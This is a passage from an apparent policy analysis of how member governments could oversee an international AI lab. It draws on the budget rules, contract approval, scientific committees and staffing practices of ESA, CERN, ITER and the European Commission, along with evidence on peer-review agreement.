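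The directors were defending their own jobs, but their first argument is sound and applies to AI. A rule such as "no large run without adequate containment" means little until someone decides whether the containment for a particular run is adequate. But the board could decide only the hard cases and a random sample of the rest. The directors' record also weakens their case, because in 2016 most of them declined to support proposed committees on risk and human resources, which would have strengthened their supervision.

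The evidence on both sides is mostly opinion. The 2018 survey of directors and their staff had 59 responses, a response rate of 29 percent, and we can't observe how the Fund would have performed with a part-time board. Kim and colleagues credit the Fund's governance with a quick and effective response to the 2008 financial crisis, but many directors told them that management dominated decisions, so it is hard to know how much the board contributed.

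They attribute management's dominance to the managing director's powers and the directors' short terms, which typically last about 21 months. The managing director chairs the meetings and controls the staff, and although any director may put an item on the agenda, some said they had trouble doing so. The example lab's governments could instead have one of their own nominees chair the board and prepare its agenda. Longer terms would be harder to arrange because ministries like to rotate their people, but a director who stays for 21 months might see only one large model through from approval to release.

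## The budget as a means of government control

A council that meets every 90 days can't follow a lab's daily work, but it can decide how much the lab has to spend and on what. Some ways of doing this leave more to the director than others. If the governments agree only on a total for the next five years, she decides almost everything else. If a government contributes in kind, by buying equipment for the lab instead of paying cash, she never controls that money.

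### Totals for several years and budgets for one

ESA's members must agree unanimously on the agency's funding for compulsory work over the next five years. Near the end of the third year, they review the figure and agree on a new five-year total, again unanimously, according to the convention in the United Nations Treaty Series. The new total replaces the last two years of the old one. This overlap protects the agency because, if one government holds out, the old total presumably still covers two more years.

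Requiring a unanimous vote on the budget gives each government influence even over decisions that are not formally reserved for governments. In the example lab, either of the two governments that worry about hacking could refuse to agree on a five-year budget total until the director promised to consult it before large training runs. The threat is blunt because carrying it out would hurt the whole lab, including the parts the government likes.

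Unanimity can also be slow. EUMETSAT, which runs Europe's weather satellites, needed every member's consent for each new programme. *Recent Developments in EUMETSAT* (Thiem, 1995) describes a case in which work had to start at once to avoid risking a gap in the satellite data, but three members had agreed only in principle and had not given their final signatures. The members started anyway, promising to reconsider if a signature failed to arrive, and all three signatures did arrive.

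The yearly budget binds the director more closely. At both CERN and ESA, the director-general must submit a draft budget for the next calendar year by 1 September. ESA's general budget needs the votes of two-thirds of all members, so in a council of nine, four governments could block the yearly budget, while one could block the five-year total. CERN's management also draws up a medium-term plan covering about five years and revises it every year. The plan helps finance ministries anticipate future budgets, but the council still votes on each year's budget.

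A yearly budget vote gives the council less control if the director can sign contracts that last several years. Suppose two-thirds of the lab's computing money goes on contracts from earlier years. The council can then change at most a third of this year's computing spending. ESA's convention distinguishes the authority to sign contracts from the payments that follow, and a member that leaves ESA must still pay its share under contracts that the council had already authorized. The example lab's council should vote each year on both the amount the director may commit in contracts and the amount the lab may pay out that year.

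### Headings and contract limits

CERN's *Financial Protocol Annexed to the Convention*, signed in 1953, divides the budget under general headings. The director-general may not move money from one heading to another without the authority of the Finance Committee, which only advises on most other matters. The committee also determines the exact form of the budget estimates, and the director-general's freedom depends a good deal on that form. An AI lab's director would need permission to spend security money on processors if the budget had separate headings for computing, staff and security, but not if a single heading for operations covered all three.

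Budget headings don't stop the lab's director from moving processors from security tests to the next large model, because the lab pays the same for the machines either way.

Under another rule that CERN and ESA share, a proposal that costs extra money does not count as approved until the council has approved an estimate of the cost. This protects the director as well as the governments, because ministers can't announce an ambitious new aim and leave the director to find the money.

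A limit on the value of contracts gives governments even tighter control, and Intelsat's committee had to vote on contracts one by one. ESA's rule is more practical. For large contracts, the director general submits a purchasing plan to the council before inviting bids. He picks the winner and signs without returning to the council, unless he wants to depart from its instructions or it has asked in advance to review that contract. He reports regularly on the contracts he has awarded. Under this rule, a lab's governments could object to buying from a particular country before any supplier had bid, and a supplier with scarce processors to sell wouldn't have to wait for nine governments to approve the contract.

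### Money for chosen programmes

Governments have more control when each decides which programmes its own money will support. ESA's optional programmes work this way. The agency's ministerial meeting in Bremen in November 2025 showed how much governments can change without outvoting anyone.

ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, proposed a budget of €22.254 billion and the ministers approved €22.070 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Member States Pledge Record Level of Funding* (2025). ESA (2025) gave the final figure as €22.3 billion, 31 percent more than at the 2022 meeting, or 17 percent after inflation. The science programme, which every member must support, gets 3.5 percent more each year on top of inflation. Germany remained the largest contributor with about €5.1 billion, or 23 percent of the total, according to DLR's *Germany invests 5.4 billion euros in the future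 of European space* (2025).

Aschbacher got the total he wanted. But many programmes attracted more money than he had planned, while human and robotic exploration fell well short of the €3.7 billion ESA had projected, according to European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25* (2025). The governments could limit exploration by pledging less to it, without having to vote against it.

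A lab that copied this would probably find many governments willing to fund a model that helps design medicines, but few willing to fund security or testing, which benefit every member whether or not it pays. Security and testing would therefore belong in the compulsory budget. Optional programmes also create more committees, because the governments paying for each programme want to watch it. G. Lafferranderie, ESA's legal adviser, complained in a paper published alongside Thiem's that delegates' committees had spread perhaps too far and created the conditions for micro-management.

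ESA's members may leave an optional programme if its cost rises by more than 20 percent. A government that leaves must still pay its share of the contracts already authorized for the current phase. The rule gives the director general a strong reason to keep costs down, but one departure can lead to others. Suppose nine governments share a programme equally, its cost rises by 25 percent, and two of them leave before much of the money is committed. Each of the remaining seven then pays

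1.25 × 9/7 ≈ 1.6

times what it signed up for, and some of them may decide to leave as well. A departing government also keeps the rights it had acquired up to that date. At an AI lab, these might include a claim to every model that existed when it left.

### Contracts in return for contributions

ESA's members also expect their money back as work for their own companies. The convention measures this with a return coefficient:

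return coefficient = a country's share of contracts ÷ its share of contributions.

The ideal value of the coefficient is 1. In calculating it, ESA gives more weight to contracts with more technological interest, so that no country gets only the less interesting work. The 1975 text set a minimum of 0.8 and forbids the council to go below that. If a country is below the minimum at a three-yearly review, the director general has a year to correct it. If that fails, the director general must propose measures that put the country's claim ahead of the agency's normal rules for awarding contracts.

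This would be hard on an AI lab, which spends most of its money on a few kinds of equipment that few countries make. Suppose the example lab spends its whole $20 billion on contracts, and one member's companies win all $12 billion of the computing contracts. The other eight countries share the remaining $8 billion equally, so each gets 5 percent of the contracts for 11.1 percent of the contributions, a coefficient of 0.45. To bring all eight up to 0.8, the lab would have to place $14.2 billion with their companies. It could then buy less than half of its computing from the companies it preferred.

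EUMETSAT rejects guaranteed returns. It buys by open international tender, at fixed prices and with penalties for delay. Thiem, its head of administration, reported very satisfactory results, though he isn't a neutral judge because his office ran the system. EUMETSAT mostly bought repeat copies of satellites that ESA had developed. Buying processors is similar, since price and delivery date matter more than what a country's engineers learn, so a lab could reasonably buy processors by open tender and spread its research contracts among the members.

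### ITER, where the members bought the parts

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, and they contribute mostly in kind so that each member's industry gains experience. The EU supplies 45.5 percent of the value and the others about 9 percent each. Each member has its own purchasing office, or domestic agency, which is legally independent of the central organization. The director-general had to assemble a nuclear machine from parts that these agencies had ordered from contractors who didn't answer to him.

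The vacuum vessel, the steel ring in which the fusion will take place, was one of the parts affected. Europe was to make seven of its nine sectors and South Korea two. The contractors used different techniques and tolerances, each had to prove its methods separately, and any change to one component affected others. In 2015, soon after becoming director-general, Bigot wrote in *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion* that the resulting arguments had already cost tens of millions of euros. Members also feared having to pay for changes to their own parts, so disputes about the best design were usually about money too. Bigot told Nuclear Engineering International that one dispute had gone on for six years without a decision.

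Contributions in kind also weakened the governments' control, because each member valued its own parts in its own currency and nobody could state a total cost. American estimates for a 9.1 percent share ranged from $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). The GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the American estimates could not serve as a baseline, partly because they depended on an unreliable international schedule.

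The ITER agreement requires an outside assessment of management every two years. William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led the 2013 assessment with two colleagues (Fusion Power Associates, *ITER Council Focuses on Management*, 2014). ITER never officially published the report, but its summary leaked. The reviewers warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". They found weak leadership, no realistic schedule, and a central organization and domestic agencies that worked largely separately. They also described a culture closer to a university's than a construction project's, in which debates went on at length and "key decisions lacked ownership" (Claessens, *How to Manage Such a Complex Program*, 2020).

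The council deserved some of the blame. An Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011, and Madia's group told the council members to start acting like a board of directors. This time, in February 2014, the council approved reforms in response to all the recommendations. That spring, the senator in charge of the American energy budget increased the pressure to carry them out by threatening to delete $150 million for ITER.

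### The reforms of 2015

Bigot took the job on condition that he would have full authority over the project. He could now make any technical decision he believed to be in its interest, according to Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed* (2015). He and the heads of the seven domestic agencies formed an executive project board, which meets at least once a month. The council promised to quickly settle any dispute the board couldn't.

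The council also created a reserve fund that Bigot could spend at his discretion on design changes. All members pay into it according to their shares, so a member no longer has to oppose a good design because its own part will cost more. Bigot thought a reserve should be about 20 percent of manufacturing costs, though he told Physics Today that ITER's would be "several percent". In return, the council gained a better way to check on him. According to slides by Bigot (2015), it agreed on 29 milestones for 2016 and 2017 and would monitor whether the project met them.

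Costs still rose and the schedule still slipped. The 2010 plan set completion for 2020. In 2016 Bigot asked for roughly €4 billion more and did not expect first plasma, the first test of the machine with superheated gas, before 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A new plan in 2024 moved the start of research to 2034, with a more complete machine, and delayed the use of real fusion fuel by four years, to 2039. Becoulet, who presented the plan for ITER, listed late deliveries, quality problems, difficulties with the regulator, Covid and unrealistic earlier plans among the reasons. The change added about €5 billion, according to IFPiLM's *ITER's new project baseline*. The cost of the whole project has risen from $18 billion to $32.4 billion in 2023 dollars, according to American congressional researchers cited in Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare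 reactor termonuclear*.

ITER has done better against the new plan, although this plan is easier to keep to because management had just lengthened the schedule by several years. ITER (2025) reported that the project was slightly ahead of schedule and under budget in both 2024 and 2025. In July 2026 workers installed the sixth of nine vessel modules almost half a year early, and the last sector arrived in October after 16 years in production, according to Channel 24's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*. Europe ended up making five sectors and South Korea four.

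The history is good evidence that separating responsibility from purchasing is expensive, but much weaker evidence that a strong director can repair the damage. This is because the members had already placed many of the orders by 2015, and Bigot thought it was too late to undo decisions such as the one about the vessel.

EFAI could have the same problem, since its member states plan to contribute computing time on public machines. If three of the example lab's nine members each contributed its $2.2 billion by running a data centre, the director would control only $5.3 billion of a $12 billion computing budget. She would still have to answer for a training run that failed because one member's machines were late or didn't work well with the others'.

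### Two ways to approve $12 billion of computing

Suppose the example lab allocates $12 billion of its $20 billion to computing, somewhat more than the half we assumed earlier. It keeps 10 percent of that, $1.2 billion, as a reserve and plans to spend the other $10.8 billion as follows.

| Size of each contract | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million | 5 | $3.0 billion |
| $300 million | 10 | $3.0 billion |
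| $100 million | 30 | $3.0 billion |
| $10 million | 180 | $1.8 billion |

We also assume that one contract in three needs an important change during the year, and that the council must approve the change if it approved the contract. Including the budget vote, the council then makes this many decisions a year.

| What the council approves | Decisions a year | Share of planned spending it approves contract by contract |
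|---|---|---|
| Every contract above $50 million | 61 | 83% |
| Every contract above $200 million | 21 | 56% |
| Every contract above $500 million | about 8 | 28% |
| A yearly total with a 10% reserve | 1 to 1.3 | none |

With a $50 million threshold, the council takes about 15 decisions at each of its four meetings, and contracts wait 45 days on average. Most of this work achieves little. If each government independently approves 95 percent of requests and approval takes seven votes, the council refuses about one request every two years.

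With a yearly total, the council has to vote again only if overruns exhaust the reserve. Suppose the cost of each contract above $50 million typically differs from the plan by 25 percent in one direction or the other (a standard deviation, on a bell curve). If the errors are unrelated, many of them cancel, and the typical error in the total is

0.25 × √(5 × 600² + 10 × 300² + 30 × 100²) ≈ $433 million.

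The reserve then runs out in about three years out of a thousand. But if processor prices rise everywhere, all the contracts exceed their budgets at once. The typical error is a quarter of $9 billion, or $2.25 billion, and the reserve runs out in about three years out of ten. A reserve of 20 percent, Bigot's figure, would reduce this to about one year in nine, but contracts would be cut to make room for it.

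The governments could sensibly approve the yearly total, the reserve and the five largest contracts, which would add only about seven decisions a year. The largest contracts are the most likely to commit the lab for several years and to determine which country hosts the machines.

### Why control of money is only partial control

None of these votes decides what the lab will build. Suppose a processor like the H100 costs $2 an hour, including its purchase and its electricity. Then $12 billion pays for about 685,000 processors running all year. The 90-day run on 100,000 processors that we worked out earlier, of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, costs

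100,000 × 2,160 hours × $2 ≈ $430 million.

The lab could use the rest for thousands of small experiments or, at the same cost, put every processor into one 90-day run almost seven times as large. The reserve alone would pay for nearly three runs of the smaller size, so the council should restrict the reserve to overruns on projects it has already approved.

The council could budget processor hours as well as dollars, giving each programme a set number. The director would need permission to move hours between programmes, for example from security tests to the next model, just as CERN's director-general needs permission to move money. This works less well for general-purpose models, because the same run may improve a model's skill at medicine, programming and hacking at once, and its hours can't be divided among them. A government that cares about a particular run therefore needs a say over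 the run itself.

As algorithms improve, any limit on spending does less to limit a lab's abilities. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year and prices didn't change, a model that costs $430 million to train today would cost $54 million in three years and $27 million in four, which is below the $50 million threshold. To hold the lab's abilities constant, the council would have to halve the computing budget every year, and a lab that accepted this would soon have little reason to exist. If the council instead kept the budget at $12 billion, it would pay for more capable models every year without having voted for them.

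Budget votes, like contract thresholds, also do not cover acts that cost almost nothing, such as publishing a model's weights. Nor does cutting next year's budget remove a model that already exists.

The lab may also earn money. If it sold access to its models for $5 billion a year, the director could lose a quarter of the governments' contributions without having to cut spending. The founding agreement should therefore require the council to approve all spending, including any funded by sales or private partners.

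## Scientific committees and peer review in choosing the programme

A budget limits what a lab's director may spend, but someone still has to judge her research plan, and a committee of outside scientists can tell the governments whether it is sound. In the model of delegation, review by a committee did worse than leaving the choice to the director when her staff's papers left out too much. Outside scientists are more likely to notice such omissions.

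The same scientists can protect management from plans that governments choose for national advantage. Suppose five of the example lab's nine governments each want a $500 million research centre at home, worth $300 million to its host and nothing to anyone else. If all nine share the costs equally, each pays $278 million for the five centres. Each host gains about $22 million, and the five hosts can pass the package by a simple majority. The lab then spends $2.5 billion on centres worth $1.5 billion. (The package would fail if it needed six votes, because a sixth centre would raise each government's share to $333 million, more than a centre is worth to its host.) A director who objects alone may seem to be defending her own projects, so she is in a stronger position if respected scientists have already advised against the centres in writing.

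### Eminent scientists at CERN, national delegates at ESA

CERN's council set up its Scientific Policy Committee at its first session, in October 1954, according to CERN's *Scientific Policy Committee Revised Terms of Reference* (2008). The committee advises on research priorities, the medium-term plan and senior appointments, and compares the laboratory's achievements with its yearly goals. It decides only how to organize its own work, but the council listens to its advice. In June 2026, for example, the council approved the draft budget for 2027 on the recommendation of this committee and the Finance Committee, as CERN's *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026) records.

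CERN says that the council appoints members for scientific eminence, regardless of nationality, and that some come from outside the member states. *Membership of the Scientific Policy Committee* (CERN) lists a Japanese scientist who served from 2019 to 2024. The current rules (CERN, 2023) bar members of national delegations. Appointed members serve a single four-year term, so they don't have to please anyone to be reappointed. A selection committee of seven scientists and former office-holders proposes one candidate for each vacancy, so the governments can refuse a candidate but can't choose from a list.

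The director-general must give the committee all the information it needs. The director-general and scientific delegates from the member states usually attend its meetings, but it can also meet without them. The committee is not fully independent of management, because its voting members include the chairs of CERN's experiment committees, whom the director for research and computing appoints, according to CERN's *Types of Members*. The director-general chairs a separate Research Board, which approves individual experiments. At the June 2026 session, the council was only told that the board had approved an experiment called NA60+/DICE. So the governments take outside advice on the programme as a whole, and management chooses the experiments within it.

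The national delegates on ESA's Science Programme Committee can make decisions on the council's behalf. According to ESA, they follow each mission from selection to execution and often bring experts. Letting them decide saves the council a second vote and means that the governments paying for a mission have agreed to it themselves. But a delegate whose country's institutes hope to build an instrument for one mission has a reason to prefer that mission. ESA's rule on returning contracts to each country may weaken this motive, since every member gets some work whichever mission is chosen.

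EMBL's founding agreement also requires a scientific advisory committee. Its members serve in a personal capacity and advise the council on the director-general's proposals for the programme. The director-general draws up a list of committee candidates for the council to consider, which gives management more say over its own reviewers than it has at CERN.

An AI lab could have both a committee of eminent scientists to give advice and a committee of national delegates to decide. The scientific committee would be hard to fill because, as with scientific delegates to the council, many qualified people work for competing companies or own shares in them. The lab can require members to declare such interests and stay out of some discussions, but a rule that excluded everyone with a stake would also exclude much of the expertise.

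### The European Strategy update of 2024 to 2026

Every few years, CERN's council also looks beyond its own committee and asks particle physicists across Europe what the field should do next. The result is the European Strategy for Particle Physics, and its latest update had to recommend a successor to the Large Hadron Collider.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | The council launches the update |
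| June 2024 | The council appoints a secretary and sets up the European Strategy Group, which will write the recommendations |
| September 2024 | The council appoints eight members of a group that will prepare a briefing book |
| 31 March 2025 | Deadline for written proposals |
| 26 May 2025 | Deadline for further comments from national communities of physicists |
| 23–27 June 2025 | Open symposium in Venice |
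| End of September 2025 | Briefing book due |
| 14 November 2025 | Last deadline for national comments |
| 1–5 December 2025 | The Strategy Group drafts its recommendations in Ascona, Switzerland |
| 12 December 2025 | The council receives them |
| 22 May 2026 | The council adopts the update in Budapest |

The dates come from CERN Courier (2024), Jakobs's *A call to engage* (2025), CERN's *Call for Input*, the European Physical Society's *The European Strategy for Particle Physics reaches an important milestone* (2025) and CERN's *Council Resolution on the 2026 Update of the European Strategy* (2026).

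The process took 26 months. Gathering proposals took about a year, debate and drafting took eight months, and the governments then considered the result for more than five. They still did not approve a collider, and in their resolution they called the strategy a scientific vision and left the decision on whether to build one until 2028.

The organizers set rules to make the proposals comparable. Jakobs, the strategy's secretary, said that submissions could not exceed ten pages. Projects that needed at least 250 million Swiss francs of investment had to supply a standard set of technical data and results on common benchmarks. The organizers received 263 contributions, according to the European Physical Society's *European Strategy for Particle Physics* (2025). An AI lab could adopt nearly the same rules and ask each team that wants a large training run to report results from a common set of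 tests on its trial models.

The Strategy Group recommended an electron–positron collider called the FCC-ee. The council had also asked for a ranked list of alternatives, but the group offered a reduced version of the same machine, about 15 percent cheaper to build, and declined to rank the other options without knowing why the first choice might fail. The council voted unanimously for the update, according to *Regrouping for success* by the council's president, Fountas (2026). Some governments wanted more before they could approve the money, and CERN's management promised them an analysis of the options on paper. But the council didn't support developing an alternative design in parallel. By then the physicists had largely settled which collider the governments would vote on, though the governments could still refuse it.

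That is a reasonable result if the question is which collider would produce the best physics. Particle physicists are less well placed to judge whether Europe should pay for a collider at all, because they would use it. Switzerland appointed its own committee to assess the feasibility study, with members from federal offices, the canton of Geneva and two research institutions, according to SERI, the Swiss state secretariat for research. Some of an AI lab's member governments might similarly want their own AI testers.

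Twenty-six months is not long to consult on a collider that would start five to seven years after the present one closes in 2041, but it would be far too long for a training run that lasts 90 days. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year, as we assumed earlier, it falls by a factor of about 4.5 during such a consultation, and the proposals from the first months would describe runs several times larger than necessary. An AI lab could consult much faster, because its teams could probably write ten pages in a fortnight, while CERN had to wait for physicists in dozens of countries to agree on national positions.

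### How far expert reviewers agree

Committees of scientists are useful only if their verdicts depend more on the plan than on who reads it. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, tested this by imitating the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They had 43 experienced reviewers assess the same group of 25 real applications, and found no agreement on quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. According to Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, one reason was that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

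Discussion didn't solve the problem, because each panel reached a shared opinion that another panel would not have reached. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reported agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05.

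The test was hard because the NIH had funded every application in it, some at once and the others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. The reviewers were therefore trying to separate excellent plans from good ones, and the study doesn't show whether they would have recognised a bad one. Choosing the wrong plan also does less harm when the plans are nearly equal in quality.

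In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran a similar test by sending some papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 23 percent of them, compared with about 35 percent if both had decided at random, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Because the conference accepts fewer than a quarter of its papers, the other committee would have rejected roughly half of the papers that one committee accepted. Many of the disputes concerned borderline papers. Disagreement falls to 16 percent if we count the committees as agreeing when one rejected a paper that the other only marginally accepted, or one accepted a paper that the other only narrowly rejected.

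A committee can partly make up for disagreement with numbers. If r is the reliability of one review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from the proposals themselves, then the average of k independent reviews has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.25, the average score of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.5, and that of nine reviewers reaches 0.75, the usual standard for "good". This value of r is realistic. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found values from 0.18 to 0.29, so the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers for each application to reach 0.75. They also found that specialists disagreed about 15 percent more than other reviewers, perhaps because they notice more to argue about. However, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports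 high agreement among reviewers of European fellowships and training networks.

The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. If the reviewers all rely on papers by the director's staff, they will share some errors, and averaging can't remove those. Suppose the shared errors have a variance of 2 and each reviewer's own errors a variance of 6. Averaging three reviews then leaves a variance of 2 + 6/3 = 4, and averaging nine leaves about 2.7. Adding 0.5 for a five-day wait, as in the earlier model, gives a loss of 4.5 with three reviewers and 3.2 with nine. Leaving the decision to the director gives a loss of 4, so the governments would do worse with three reviewers than with none, but better with nine.

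A committee examining a lab's main programme has an advantage over an NIH grant reviewer, who reads a finished proposal and scores it. The committee can question the staff, ask for another trial and see a revised plan. CERN's collider study went to the Scientific Policy Committee, the Finance Committee and independent expert committees before the council discussed it in November 2025 (CERN, 2025). The experiments on peer review did not test a process like this, but they suggest that governments should trust a committee's warning about a serious flaw more than its ranking of two good plans, and should collect written opinions before the members start talking.

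However, they measured agreement, and experts can agree and still be wrong. For example, a committee whose members have all spent their careers on large language models may easily agree that the lab should build a larger one.

### Programme directors with wide freedom

If experts disagree this much, a plan that needs all of them to approve it has to be uncontroversial. A bold plan that half of all qualified reviewers would support has only a one-in-eight chance (0.5³) of winning over all three members of a panel. The American defence research agency ARPA, now called DARPA, instead hires a programme director with an ambitious idea and lets her choose the projects, make grants and pick partners for a limited time. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual limit at five to seven years.

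Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) does most of its scrutiny at the beginning. A new programme director spends three months refining a plan and defending it before the agency's leaders and independent experts. She must set out her strategy, the resources she needs, how she will measure success and when others should check her progress. She then has wide freedom between those checks.

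The example lab's council meets every three months, so the governments could agree on a field of research at one meeting and have the experts' verdict on a plan by the next.

Petropoulos and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, adapt this to a European AI lab. The lab's research director would appoint a panel of independent experts for each programme. The panel would spend three months helping the programme director plan it, recommend whether management should approve the plan, and evaluate the work afterwards. Programmes with sensitive results would go to in-house teams, often at secure sites, and the others to networks of universities and companies. At least a quarter of the lab's computing and staff spending would go to basic research on how AI systems work and how to make them reliable, so that quick applications couldn't crowd it out. A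 board of political representatives would approve only the major strategic decisions.

The panels would do less for the governments than CERN's committee does, because they would report to management. They would also judge plans they had helped to write, and few people are hard on their own work. The proposal partly makes up for this with two more expert boards that report to the governments' representatives. A simpler remedy would be to send each panel's recommendation, including any dissent, to the governments as well as to management.

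There is little firm evidence that the ARPA method works better than committees. Its admirers point to successes such as the early internet, but nobody knows what the same money would have produced under ordinary peer review. Petropoulos and colleagues blame DARPA's weaker later results on added bureaucracy, and acknowledge that it is too early to judge ARIA, which dates from 2023.

The method also suits many small bets better than a few large ones. DARPA spends about $4.1 billion a year across many programmes and can afford for most of them to fail, whereas one 90-day run on all of the example lab's processors would cost about $3 billion. Giving programme directors freedom is riskier when a mistake could harm outsiders. If nine directors each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking that a dangerous experiment is safe, and any of them may go ahead alone, the chance that at least one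 does so is 61 percent (1 − 0.9⁹). For such an experiment, having to satisfy several reviewers who seldom agree is an advantage.

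## Seconded national staff and independent international staff

The governments can influence the lab as a group through votes, budgets and committees. A single government could also try to influence it privately by calling one of its own citizens on the staff. If one of the example lab's two worried governments asked a citizen on the testing team to look harder for faults in the new model, the other eight might never know. International organizations have a rule against this, and how well the rule works depends partly on who employs the staff.

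### The rule and Hammarskjöld's defence of it

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and member states promise not to try to influence them. Article VI of CERN's convention has nearly the same wording. Staff still serve the governments collectively, because the council instructs the director, who instructs the staff. The rule only stops each government from steering its own citizens separately, which would be a form of agency drift that the council could hardly detect.

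An international staff independent of national governments was a new idea after the First World War. Hammarskjöld (1961) writes in *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* that the earliest plan for the League of Nations had nine national secretaries, each with a staff from his own country. Eric Drummond, the League's first secretary-general, instead built a staff that answered only to the League. When governments were setting up the United Nations in 1945, one proposed that every appointment should require the consent of the candidate's own government, and a large majority rejected this.

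Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN's Secretary-General, gave this lecture at Oxford while the Soviet Union was accusing him of bias in the Congo crisis. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told the American journalist Walter Lippmann that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". Hammarskjöld partly agreed. He said an official has sympathies and ideals like anyone else, but can be aware of them and keep them from influencing his actions, as we expect of a judge. Two weeks later he told reporters that there may be no neutral man, but there can be neutral action.

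A judge, however, has a body of law to apply. Hammarskjöld admitted that governments often gave him only the minimum instructions they could agree on. His basic mandate in the Congo was a single paragraph, under which he was to help a government that soon split into rival factions. He filled the gaps with the Charter, precedents, private talks with delegations and advisory committees of governments with opposing views. A lab's director would have few precedents. A tester who applies a written pass mark should find it easier to act neutrally than a director who has to decide whether a strange test result matters.

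Hammarskjöld was also defending his own conduct, and his test was whether the official knows himself to be free of improper influence. Only the official can apply that test, but governments can check the terms on which staff work.

### Contract, pay, career and immunity

A seconded employee is on loan from a national employer and expects to return to it. Secondment changes four things that help an international official refuse a request from home.

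An independent official's contract is with the organization, so her government can't dismiss her. American authorities tested this in 1952 and 1953, when they publicly investigated the loyalty of Americans on the UN staff. The Secretary-General replied that if he dismissed someone on a government's suspicion, or on evidence it would not show him, he would in effect be taking instructions from that government. The United States eventually recognized this principle in its procedures. A government that seconds an official has less need to press the organization to dismiss her, since it can usually decline to renew the secondment.

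The European Commission, the EU's executive, borrows about a thousand "seconded national experts". Their home employers keep paying their salaries, and the Commission adds an allowance for living abroad.

A government probably influences its secondees more through their careers than through their salaries. Dutch experts at the Commission were 40 years old on average when they started. Someone who leaves for two years at 40 and retires at 65 expects to spend 23 of her remaining 25 working years back home, where her old employer will decide on her promotions. The commission that prepared the UN's staff rules in 1945 concluded that secondees could not be expected "fully to subordinate the special interests of their countries".

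Immunity stops a government from prosecuting an official for what she did in her job. The UN Charter grants UN staff the immunities they need to work independently, while CERN's convention leaves the details to agreements with each member state. A secondee may have the same legal immunity, but her ministry can still decline to promote her.

Hammarskjöld still wanted some seconded staff, particularly for technical and diplomatic tasks. He thought an organization would come under serious strain if short-term officials made up more than about a third of its staff.

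### What governments and the lab gain from secondment

A new lab has no employees, but its member governments already employ people who can guard a data centre or test software for flaws, and could second them to the lab. The European Commission similarly uses secondees for expertise that its permanent staff lack. Suvarierol and van den Berg, in *Bridge-Builders or Bridgeheads in Brussels?*, add that Dutch candidates had trouble with the entrance examination for permanent posts, so secondment was a safe way to get Dutch officials into the Commission.

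Secondees may also come with security clearance. The UN had no investigators of its own and had to ask governments about the people it wanted to hire. A lab would be in the same position, but it could skip this step for officials whose own government had already cleared them, provided the other eight governments accepted the clearance. A government that vets candidates can also block those it dislikes, so the lab could follow the UN, which accepted information from governments but made the final decision itself.

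Governments may trust a lab more if people they know work there, and the lab can learn from those people what their governments will accept. While still writing a draft, permanent Commission officials asked Dutch secondees how the Netherlands would react to it.

Governments also hope that secondees will bring knowledge home, but this worked less well than the Dutch had expected. Of 43 former secondees, only 27 still worked for the organization that had sent them. Many said that their ministry had shown little interest in what they were learning and had no suitable job for them afterwards, and 17.5 percent no longer used their Commission contacts.

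### What surveys say about loyalty

The largest survey of secondees' loyalty is fairly reassuring. *National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence* (Trondal, Murdoch and Geys, 2015) describes a web questionnaire sent in early 2011 to all 1,098 experts then seconded to the Commission. About 400 answered. They rated how far they felt they acted as a representative of the Commission, and how far as a representative of their country's government. They also rated how much weight they gave to the interests of each when putting forward a proposal. The researchers subtracted the government score from the Commission score, and on both questions the experts leaned towards the Commission.

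The survey found only weak evidence that experts who planned to go home leaned more towards their governments, as they would if career worries drove their behaviour. How the Commission treated them mattered more. Experts who felt they were treated like permanent staff acted more in line with the Commission's interests, although loyal people may also be more inclined to feel well treated.

The secondees a lab would worry about may differ from the average. *Representative bureaucracy and seconded national government officials in the European Commission* (Murdoch, Trondal and Geys, 2016) found that seconded experts were more likely to see themselves as representing their governments if they came from countries whose citizens wanted to keep powers at the national level. In the example lab, the secondees most likely to see themselves this way might therefore come from the governments that already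 distrust the lab.

All these results are self-reported by officials whose rules forbid them to take instructions from home. Nearly two thirds of the experts didn't answer, and those who felt compromised had the least reason to answer. Secondees also made up just under 10 percent of the Commission's policy officials (1,077 of 11,052, by Suvarierol and van den Berg's count), so new arrivals joined teams of mostly permanent colleagues. The survey doesn't show how they would behave in a lab where half the staff were on loan.

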